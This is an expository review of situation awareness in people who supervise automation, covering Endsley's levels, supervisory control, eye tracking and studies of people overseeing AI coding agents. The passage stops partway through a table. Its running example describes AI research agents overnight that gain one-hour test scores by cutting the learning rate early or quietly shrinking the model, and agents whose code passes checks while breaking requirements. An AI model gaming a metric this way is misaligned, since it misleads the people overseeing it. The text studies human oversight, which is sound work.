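# Situation awareness of people who supervise automated systems: perception, comprehension and projection

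## What situation awareness means for someone supervising a machine

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means for their goals, and what will probably happen next. The idea comes from military aviation. American fighter crews returning from the wars in Korea and Vietnam reportedly used the phrase for whatever let one pilot anticipate another's next move. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took it up in the late 1980s. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field, shows that the phrase hardly appeared in Google's collection of scanned books before 1988, and that its use then rose steeply.

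In 1988 Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the definition that most researchers still use. It divides awareness into perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3). A 2026 review, *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, describes this model as the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare and human–robot interaction. AI papers also use "situational awareness" for a different subject, an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

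### Supervisory control

Endsley's early subjects were mostly pilots, who flew their own aircraft. In many jobs now, the machine acts and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls this supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary of Sheridan's 2021 account, compares it to managing staff, because the person gives directives, the automation turns them into detailed action, and the person receives summarised feedback. The supervisor first plans what the machine should do, then teaches it (gives it its instructions), monitors it, intervenes if she must, and learns from the outcome for next time.

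A supervisor rarely sees the work itself, so she has to build her awareness of it from a summary that shows only what the system's designers decided to report.

*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes how automation relieved flight crews of having too much to do but gave them automated functions to oversee, which took more discipline and thought. Its central thesis is that awareness depends on active attention and inference, so any measure of the crew's mental workload should include the effort of staying aware.

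Supervisors differ in how closely they can follow the machine. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses people who are "on the loop", supervising an AI that works so fast, or handles so much data, that nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens. They can still switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on.

A researcher who leaves AI to run experiments overnight is in roughly this position. Suppose she wants a better training recipe for a language model, meaning the settings and mixture of data used to train it. She gives the search to a group of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. The agents propose a change to the recipe, train a small model with it for an hour, score that model on text it has not seen, and use the scores to choose the next change.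 A system like this, in which agents propose, run and interpret experiments under human supervision, is called an automated research pipeline. The researcher starts it at six in the evening and goes home. She can check on it from her laptop and stop it at any time.

Suppose she looks in at eleven. She might perceive that the five best recipes all cut the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns, much earlier than her old recipe did. She might comprehend that an early cut inflates a model's score in a one-hour test, so the high scores are little help in choosing a recipe for the weeks-long training run she is preparing. And she might project that the agents, left alone, will spend the rest of the night cutting the learning rate even earlier, and that the recipe with the best score in the morning will do worse than her old one in a full run.

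Her screen shows only the early cuts, and she has to work out the rest. A researcher who did not would see the same numbers and be pleased with them.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

At Endsley's Level 1, a person perceives the "elements in the environment" that lie inside a certain "volume of time and space". The elements are the things whose condition matters to the task. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) gives the example of an air traffic controller. One of the controller's goals is to prevent collisions and near misses, so the elements are the aircraft in the airspace, with their positions, altitudes and speeds. Perceiving the elements means noticing them and knowing their current values.

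For a supervisor, the machine is one of the elements to be aware of. According to the National Academies, a person's awareness of an AI system includes its status, its current and projected performance, and the information it has. The researcher therefore has to keep track of both how the training runs are going and what the agents are doing.

The "volume of time and space" limits what a person needs to be aware of. A controller needs to know about the aircraft in her own sector and those about to enter it. Time matters because elements change, so a position from ten minutes ago may be worthless now. A person also needs to know how long remains before something happens or before someone must act, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* points out. In the overnight search, "space" is a figure of speech, so the volume consists of the machines, the recipe files and the logs of results,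 from the first trial to the full training run the search is meant to serve.

Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", which always depends on what the person wants. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* describes this as understanding what the perceived data and cues mean in relation to goals and objectives. A pilot ten minutes from the runway and a pilot in mid-ocean may both see a fuel gauge at one quarter, but it means something different to each. Similarly, a record score at eleven at night is good news for someone who wants a high score but bad news for someone who can see how the agents got it.

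Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". Endsley did not put a number on "near". A sensible reading is that it covers the period the person's decisions affect, which is some minutes for a controller separating two aircraft and the rest of the night for the researcher deciding whether to stop the agents. She has to project both what will happen if she leaves the system alone and what will happen if she intervenes. If she lengthens each test to six hours, for example, the scores will predict the full run better, but the agents will get through a sixth as many recipes by morning. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* calls accurate projection the hallmark of a skilled expert. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that strongly endorses the concept, singles out Level 3 as both important and difficult.

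### The 1995 model

Endsley's 1995 model goes beyond a definition and tries to explain why one person has good situation awareness while another, at the same screen, has poor awareness. The model centres on a loop in which perception, comprehension and projection lead to a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action changes the environment, which the person then perceives again.

Attention and working memory limit how much situation awareness a person can have. People can attend to only a few things at a time, and they mostly don't perceive the rest. Working memory is the small, short-lived store that holds information while a person combines it. Combining several readings and predicting how a situation will develop both use working memory, so comprehension and projection suffer when it is full. Novices reach this limit quickly, as do experienced people in situations that are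 new to them.

A mental model, which is a person's lasting internal picture of how a system works, helps experienced people. The National Academies distinguish it from situation awareness by how fast each changes. Situation awareness needs constant updating, and this happens within mental models, which are more general and more static. The researcher's mental model might include the fact that agents try to raise whatever score they are given, and that early cuts to the learning rate look good in short tests. Her situation awareness at eleven o'clock is knowing that this is happening tonight.

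In Endsley's account, mental models help because they let people recognise a situation instead of reasoning it out. An expert controller recognises a familiar pattern when two aircraft are going to conflict, and recalls what it means, how it usually continues and sometimes the right response. A novice has to search for each piece of information, assemble the pieces and extrapolate, all within the same small working memory. But recognition is just as quick and easy when the mental model is wrong. Someone who believes that one-hour scores carry over to long runs will misread the researcher's screen quickly and confidently.

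Goals are the other aid, because they direct a person's attention to what bears on her purpose and determine what counts as meaningful. But a supervisor who attended only to her current goal would miss an alarm about something else, so in the model, people alternate between attention driven by goals and attention captured by striking events. Expectations also matter, since people are quicker to notice what they expect to see and may overlook what they don't. The model also includes external conditions, such as the quality of the displays, the workload (too little is harmful as well as too much), the complexity of the system and automation.

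Wickens adds a distinction between working memory and long-term memory and relates it to how fast the situation changes. A controller's understanding of the situation is out of date within moments, while the researcher's may stay accurate for an hour, long enough for her to rely on it after she leaves the screen.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, distinct from the process of reaching it, called situation assessment, and from the decisions and performance that follow. The researcher's results therefore don't reliably show how aware she was. She may understand at eleven that the search has gone astray but let it run because she has already paid for the computing time. Or she may notice nothing, and a power cut may stop the search before it does much harm.

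Critics of the concept have complained for decades that ignoring this separation leads to circular reasoning, in which an operator's error is explained by her loss of awareness and that loss is inferred from the error. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness independently of performance, for instance with probes, which are questions about the current situation that they score against its true state. They can then test whether awareness is correlated with performance. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. Critics have objected that the analysis kept only positive, statistically significant correlations, and a sample chosen that way cannot show how often the link fails to appear.

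### Deeper levels, in no fixed order

Endsley's levels 1, 2 and 3 are ordered by depth of awareness. As Human Factors 101 explains, a person who understands the current situation has better awareness than one who reads the data off a screen without understanding it, but nobody has to pass through the levels in sequence. Some writers misread them as a sequence. For example, *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey, calls projection a "serial product" of the two levels before it.

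The levels influence each other. Comprehension guides the search for new data, and those data then inform comprehension, which is why *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* calls the model iterative. Someone who understands what kind of situation she is in can also assume likely values for things she has not perceived, so *Situation Awareness*, a summary of Endsley's work, describes the levels as not strictly sequential.

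The researcher could easily work from the top down. Before opening her laptop, she might expect from earlier nights that the agents will have found some way to do well in short tests. Because of that projection, she goes straight to the learning rates and skips forty other columns. But if tonight's agents have exploited something else, such as test text that leaked into the training data, she will be looking at the wrong column.

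In 2015 Endsley reviewed the criticisms of the model and attributed them to misunderstandings of it, including the idea that it is linear. One rejoinder was that a diagram of boxes and arrows remains static and linear even with a feedback loop drawn on it. That is a fair complaint about the model as an account of how thinking unfolds from moment to moment, but it matters much less when the levels are used to sort what a person knows at a given moment from what she does not.

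### Degree of automation

How much a supervisor has to infer depends partly on how much work she has handed to the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four broad classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The machine can do none, some or all of the work in each class. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does and how much authority it has. It rises when the machine does more of the work in any one class, and when it moves from gathering information towards deciding and acting.

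The overnight search could sit almost anywhere on this range:

| Stage | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The researcher opens the log of each run | An agent reads all the logs and extracts the figures it ranks as important |
| Information analysis | She plots the results and compares them | An agent ranks the recipes and writes an explanation of why the best ones work |
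| Action selection | An agent suggests changes and she chooses one | The agents choose the next twenty changes without asking |
| Action implementation | She launches every run | The agents launch, stop and restart runs themselves |

The first two stages resemble how a person becomes aware of a situation. An agent that collects and interprets results does the sort of work the researcher would do to reach Levels 1 and 2, but this doesn't by itself make her aware of the situation. She may read and understand the agent's explanation, or she may read only the ranking. The out-of-the-loop problem is the reduced ability of people removed from active control to notice and understand automation failures and take over. The question behind it is whether people lose comprehension and projection as the machine takes over more of the work.

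Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and that it can give them new coordination work. For example, a researcher who used to run experiments herself now has to write instructions for the system that runs them, decide when to check on it, and judge whether its summary is complete.

The four stages are more reliable as a vocabulary than as a theory of behaviour. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers find in real life. They want the field to shift from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. Supervisors of two pipelines with the same entries in all four rows of the table could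 still know very different amounts if only one pipeline reported its failed runs.

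## Perception: what the supervisor notices, and what eye tracking can show

A supervisor cannot notice failed runs if the pipeline reports only the successful ones. Perception (Level 1) can therefore fail through no fault of the supervisor.

Suppose that a third of the runs in the researcher's overnight search have crashed. The agents' summary may omit the crashes, or it may list them in a column that she never scrolls to. If she does scroll to it, she may look at the column without noticing the crashes because she is thinking about the best score. Or she may notice them, stop to answer a message from a colleague, and have forgotten them by the time she decides whether to let the search continue. A fuller summary could help if the crashes were omitted but not if she forgot them, and telling her to pay more attention won't help her notice crashes that aren't in the summary.

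In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley reviewed incident reports that pilots had sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found that 76% of the awareness errors arose at the level of perception. They classified the errors with a taxonomy by Endsley, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* later applied to hospital incidents. Its categories for perception are unavailable data, data that was hard to detect, failure to monitor or observe, misperception (such as reading 0.003 as 0.0003) and memory loss. Comprehension errors include interpreting data with the wrong mental model, and projection errors include expecting a current trend to continue for longer than it does.

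The 76% includes cases where the data never reached the pilot, so it does not measure inattention alone. Errors of perception can also hide later errors, because a pilot who never saw the fuel gauge could not have misinterpreted it. The taxonomy has no separate category for looking at something without noticing it. Such a failure is hard to establish from a written report, because a pilot who missed a warning light can seldom say afterwards whether they looked at it.

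### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses cameras to work out, many times a second, where a person is looking. People see sharply only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they turn their eyes towards whatever they want to see in detail. Researchers usually divide the display into areas of interest and count what the eyes do in each. In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, for instance, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) treated each of the four panels of a forecaster's screen as one area.

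| Measure | What it records | What researchers infer | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A pause of the gaze on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second | The person took in what was there | Her mind was elsewhere |
| Dwell time | The time her gaze spends in one area | The area matters to her | It confuses her, or she is staring |
| Scan pattern | The order in which she visits the areas, and how evenly she spreads her looks | She is comparing the areas and keeping up with them all | She is following a habit without thinking |
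| Time to first look | The delay between an event and her first fixation on it | She noticed the event at about that moment | She noticed it earlier from the corner of her eye, or looked and did not notice it |

These measures mean little unless the researcher knows what there was to see. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, give the example of a driver whose eyes move a great deal, which may be a sign of good awareness in a street full of hazards but suggests distraction in a nearly empty one. They therefore propose scoring gaze against events, by whether the person looked at the right thing at the right time.

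Eye tracking has practical advantages over SAGAT, the technique of freezing a simulation and asking people questions about it. It runs continuously, doesn't interrupt the work and doesn't depend on memory. But it only works if looking and noticing usually happen together.

### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

De Winter and colleagues tested their idea on 86 engineering students, who watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with moving pointers. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. For each crossing, the researchers checked whether the student looked at that dial within half a second of the crossing, and whether the student pressed the space bar in that time.

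Students pressed the bar for 61% of crossings when they looked at the dial and for 28% when they did not.

Some of the 39% were probably cases of looking without seeing. This also happens on the road, where many collisions involve drivers who looked towards the other vehicle and failed to see it. In other cases, students may have pressed too late, since a crossing came about once a second. The 28% also has several possible explanations. Peripheral vision is poor at detail but good at movement, so a student could notice a swinging pointer without looking directly at it. She could also rely on memory if she had seen the pointer heading for the threshold a moment before. All six dials shared one space bar, so a press meant for one dial could also count as a response to another.

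Gaze predicted detection much better when averaged over a whole session. The correlation between how often a student looked at the right dial and how many crossings she caught was 0.78 across students, compared with 0.31 across individual crossings. So an eye tracker can show fairly well who is keeping up with a display, but it is a poor guide to whether someone noticed a particular event. The 0.78 also partly reflects the choice of task, because catching a crossing requires little more than looking at the dial in time.

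The students also answered questions about the dials after each video, with the screen blank. They placed 58% of the pointers on the correct side of the threshold, where guessing would give 50%, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with their performance. They also named the dial that had last crossed its threshold and the one they would respond to next. Scores on these two questions had almost no correlation with gaze (between −0.10 and 0.13). De Winter and colleagues take the results as evidence against freezing a task to ask questions. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the pointers moved at random and represented nothing. Students therefore had little to understand or project, and no reason to remember where the pointers had been.

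Eye tracking agrees better with people's answers about a situation when the display is meaningful to them. *Comparison of Eye Movement Data to Direct Measures of Situation Awareness* (Moore, 2009) reports one study with simulated driving and another with simulated air traffic control, in which participants were asked directly about the situation. In both, people who fixated more on an important event knew more about it. How widely they spread their attention also affected their awareness.

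Argyle and colleagues studied 18 professional weather forecasters with an average of 19 years' experience. The forecasters examined rainfall and river data from real storms, then clicked on a blank map to show, for example, where conditions pointed to flash flooding now or where they expected flooding in the next two hours. A regression analysis found a moderate relationship between their eye movements and their awareness scores. The result is imprecise because the sample was small, but it suggests that skilled people's eye movements carry some information about their awareness. A fixation alone still can't show whether a forecaster has read a rain map correctly.

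### Where drivers look when the car drives itself

Researchers have collected a lot of gaze data on drivers who supervise partially automated cars. The car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 37 comparisons of gaze from 17 groups of drivers. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things. The overall shift was 0.51 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention.

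The shift appeared in every area examined. Drivers looked less at the road (0.62), more at the instrument panel (0.66) and more at other places off the road (0.40). The effect varied between studies more than chance would explain. A test found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish only positive results.

A driver who looks at the road less has fewer chances to perceive what happens there, so this is good evidence that automation makes failures of perception more likely. It doesn't show how many failures follow, because that also depends on how long each glance away from the road lasts. US government guidelines treat a task on a car's screen as distracting when it takes single glances of more than two seconds and more than twelve seconds of looking in total. An average drop in time spent looking at the road could come mostly from glances shorter than two seconds.

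Some glances away from the road may be part of supervising the automation. Vasta and Biondi class the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, but a supervisor needs to look at it to see whether the automation is still engaged. One simulator experiment in their review, by He and colleagues (2022), found that drivers using automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic would do next. A driver with less to do can use the spare attention to look at her phone or to anticipate the traffic.

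### Supervising a coding agent

A driver can see a braking lorry by looking up, but a fault in code written by an AI agent may have no visible effect until someone runs the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people supervise under these conditions.

The researchers asked 36 people, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate programmers, to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote its changes directly into the file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible fault, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two the fault was silent, so the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants wore glasses that tracked their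 gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, while software logged their messages, tests and edits.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with a known outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35 silent faults, up from 10 of 36. But their confidence was still no indication of whether they had succeeded. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

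In one task the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known that something was wrong. She could also have found the fault by reading the code.

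Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent fault. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35. They recognised the fault in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more faults by other routes. By subtraction, the 43 failures were 34 cases in which the participant never produced the revealing evidence (not necessarily the 34 with high confidence), five in which the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, and four in which the participant recognised the fault but did not fix it.

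This helps explain why gaze was of so little use. An eye tracker can show whether someone looked at a test result, but in most of the failures there was no test result that revealed the fault. The faulty code was on the screen, but participants could look at it for a long time without thinking of refunds.

Within the same person, fixation rate had no reliable link with success after adjusting for task duration and other factors. Participants made 147 fixations a minute in the tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 167 in those where they missed it, but this compares different people, who have different viewing habits. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent fault and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute during their successful task. The heart and breathing measures had no reliable link with success either.

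Time on task was more strongly associated with success than fixation rate was. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. In the adjusted analysis, longer tasks had much higher odds of success (odds ratio 5.3, 95% interval 2.5 to 11.4). The odds ratio for fixation rate was 1.7 (95% interval 0.9 to 3.2), which is consistent with no association. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful tasks than in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

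Participants must have spent some of the extra time repairing faults they had found, so the five-minute gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on a review may still miss the fault, but a very quick approval is at least a reason to ask what she checked. Her own sense of how thorough she was may also help, since the same sixteen participants rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the fault.

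A recent visible failure may also sharpen perception for a while. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between. These results suggest that vigilance may fade after a single success, but they don't establish it.

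The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from just six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Participants resolved 8% of the silent faults in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved about 40% of silent faults, so the 50% is only a modest improvement, and most of the difference comes from the six people who did unusually badly. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

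## Comprehension: knowing what the readings mean

In five cases in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a programmer had the result of a revealing test on the screen and still missed the fault. To see that a balance of £20 after a £20 charge and a £20 refund is wrong, someone has to compare it with what the customer should owe. Comprehension (Level 2) is this step of combining perceived facts and working out what they mean for one's goals.

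Suppose the researcher running the overnight search has read every figure for the best recipe. Its run lasted an hour on the same machines as the others but processed twice as much text. The agents were supposed to train a model of the same size each time, and a model of that size could not normally process that much text in an hour. The agents may have shrunk the model, in which case its score isn't comparable with the rest. If she can recall both figures but doesn't notice that they conflict, her perception is complete but her comprehension has failed.

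### Knowing the system and knowing tonight's situation

She might miss the conflict even though she knows that smaller models train faster. That knowledge is part of her mental model, whereas comprehension is her understanding of what tonight's readings mean.

One way to tell comprehension of a situation from general knowledge is to ask whether the right answer to a question depends on the day. "Why might a smaller model get through more text?" has the same answer every night, which a textbook could supply. Answering "Is tonight's best score comparable with the second best?" requires working out what happened tonight. The distinction is easy to lose in practice, and researchers dispute whether one measure used in nuclear control rooms tests operators' understanding of the plant's current state or their general knowledge.

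A supervisor can also repeat the machine's explanation without comprehending it. For example, the agents might write in their summary that the best recipe won because an early cut to the learning rate "stabilises training". The researcher can tell a colleague this without knowing what a later cut would have done, or what result would count against the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, she will pass on the mistake. Being able to answer questions the summary didn't cover is a better sign of comprehension.

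In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) used a demanding version of this test. They asked ten experienced developers to explain features they had been building with a coding agent, and graded each explanation against the code the developer had submitted, so a sensible general account of how such features work was not enough. One developer passed 112 of 136 automatic tests but scored zero out of 14 for understanding, and admitted to not really having looked at any files. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. With ten people, the study can't show how common such cases are, but it shows that working code doesn't prove that the developer understands it.

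### Right by luck, and right about only part of it

Suppose the researcher distrusts the best score because she thinks test text leaked into the training data. In fact nothing leaked, and the early cut inflated the score. She would correctly answer a yes-or-no question about whether to trust the score, but she would then clean the data, run the search again and trust a new score that is just as inflated. Comprehension therefore has to include the right reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

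People can also answer questions on a test of understanding correctly without understanding the material. In a pilot for the study of programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) saw from screen recordings that participants scrolled between quiz questions to work out one answer from the code in another. They split the quiz into separate pages to prevent this.

Suppose a weeks-long run confirms that one of the agents' recipes is better than the old one. The agents had changed the learning rate, the mixture of data and the size of the batches in which the model reads it, all at once. The researcher understands the result but not which change caused it. That is enough for using the recipe again on the same model, but not for deciding what the agents should try next or whether the recipe will suit a much larger model, because she doesn't know which changes to keep.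 Saying that a supervisor "understands" a system therefore means little without saying for what purpose. Qiao and colleagues distinguish these kinds of understanding by scoring developers' accounts of how they reached a solution separately from their accounts of how it works.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just made with AI. They recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 54 had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn.

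The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, summarised its edits and let the student accept or reject them. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only short, generic snippets, so the student had to write the code. The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow.

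Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions that another AI model had tailored to their code. They could not see the code, apart from any snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.035 |
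| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 | below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this piece were different? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Overall, agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large effect by the usual convention. They did little better than chance at picking their own snippet from a pair. But that question mostly tests memory, and a person can forget a program's wording and still understand it. The question about purpose is better evidence of a gap in comprehension, because students had the snippet in front of them and only needed to know what it did.

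The questions about changes are the closest to what a supervisor has to consider before she intervenes, and they show no gap. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their page behaved but not the code behind it. Scores of about 75% leave plenty of room for a gap, so the second explanation seems more likely. Students may also have answered from general knowledge. One question was what would happen if they renamed the label the program uses to find the line showing whose turn it is. Anyone who knows web programming can work out that the line would stop updating.

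The agent users also had more code to understand. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, and agent users with shorter files tended to understand them better. The gap in understanding between the groups remained after adjusting for how many requirements each student had met, but the length of the code may still explain some of it.

### Extending the code without the agent

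Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did about 4 percentage points better, but the 95% interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment doesn't show which group was better prepared.

Based on a statistical model, the researchers suggest that this small difference combines two larger, opposite ones. Agent users started with better code, which was associated with a gain of about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which was associated with a loss of about 20. The 20-point loss is less certain than the gap in comprehension, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random but could not assign comprehension. Students who understood their code may have been better programmers in ways the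 study did not measure.

The study measured some of the participants' skill with a 12-question quiz on web programming before the task. Chatbot users who did well in the quiz built more accurate games. Among agent users, novices' games were about as accurate as experts', but novices understood their code less well. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which agent users understood them. Expertise also predicted success in the extension task for chatbot users but not for agent users. Experts who had let the agent write their code may have had to learn how it worked, just as novices did.

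The two groups had similar quiz scores, so a lack of knowledge about web programming does not explain why agent users did worse. General knowledge helped people in both groups understand their code, but it did not make up for having an agent write it.

Students who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence in the code did not predict whether it was correct. These findings are compatible because a person can know that she doesn't understand how a program works and still be confident that it works. Balepur's agent users recognised that they understood less, but they preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

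### Learning how a system works

Shen and Tamkin studied whether people learn how a system works when AI helps them use it. The system was Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They looked at general knowledge of Trio rather than people's understanding of their own programs.

Their main experiment had 52 participants who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions and a program that retrieved records and coped with missing ones. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, participants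 knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

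In a pilot with 20 people, the gap in quiz scores had been much larger, at 1.7 standard deviations, and AI had clearly saved time. But several people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment. Two earlier pilots had failed because between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

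The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, but they plausibly attribute the result to how many errors participants met. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less from the user to weaken learning further. Coding agents in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so their users probably meet even fewer errors.

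How people used the assistant was associated with large differences in their scores:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% |
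| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

People who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code took the longest (31 minutes on average) and learned the least, so being busy with a system apparently doesn't guarantee understanding it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning. Balepur and colleagues found no similar benefit from explanations. The six students who asked their agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as the 25 who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts (65%).

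### Memory, and studies that found no loss

People who write a program themselves also remember it better, and that memory can be mistaken for understanding. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

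Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. So working with the chatbot helped them understand the code a good deal, though less than writing it alone did. They said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in programs they had written alone, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted ones. Much of the advantage of writing code alone may therefore come from memory, which would be little help to a supervisor whose system has changed since she last looked.

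Oertel and colleagues also cite two small studies that found no clear loss of comprehension. In one, with 15 people, an AI assistant improved participants' performance on an existing program but not their comprehension of it. In the other, with 21 people, comprehension was about the same with and without AI. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate effect, but they are a reason not to assume that every use of AI weakens understanding.

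### A finished program and a search still running

These experiments support the fairly specific claim that people who leave the writing of code to AI often understand the finished code less well, and that they learn less about unfamiliar tools. A finished program stays the same while its author answers questions about it, but an overnight search keeps changing, so some of what the researcher knows at eleven o'clock will be out of date by midnight. She has to know what the agents have tried, what they have abandoned and what they are doing now, and how this relates to the full training run she is preparing for.

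Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem in *Vibe-GUIDE*. They define "project comprehension" as a working understanding of how and why a system operates and how its parts relate, and argue that developers need it to decide whether to accept, redirect or correct an agent's work. But they too tested their 16 developers only after the last of three tasks. Comprehension audits, which check a supervisor's understanding during the work, would test this more directly.

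The researcher still has to understand the product to understand the process, because she can't judge how far the search has got without knowing what is in the current best recipe. If students lose track of a small game they built with an agent in under an hour, a supervisor could plausibly lose track of a night's experiments she didn't watch. But she may not need to understand every line of the agents' code. She mainly needs to know what their results mean and how the system would respond if she changed something. On the question closest to this, Balepur's agent users did as well as the students who had written their own code.

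## Projection: what the system will do next, and why automation surprises people

Balepur and colleagues asked students to predict what would happen if a piece of their code were different. Projection (Level 3) is also a kind of prediction: anticipating how a situation will develop, with or without an intervention. The students' programs were finished, but a supervisor has to predict what a running system will do, and her predictions are useful only if she makes them early enough to act on.

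### Kinds of projection

Endsley's definition doesn't divide projection any further, but a supervisor can predict the machine's next action, the state of the process it is working on, or the final result. She can look a minute or a month ahead, and can predict what will happen with or without intervention.

At eleven o'clock, the researcher running the overnight search might make these predictions:

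| What she predicts | If she leaves the agents alone | If she lengthens each test to six hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' next action | They will try an even earlier cut to the learning rate | They will retest their best recipes for longer |
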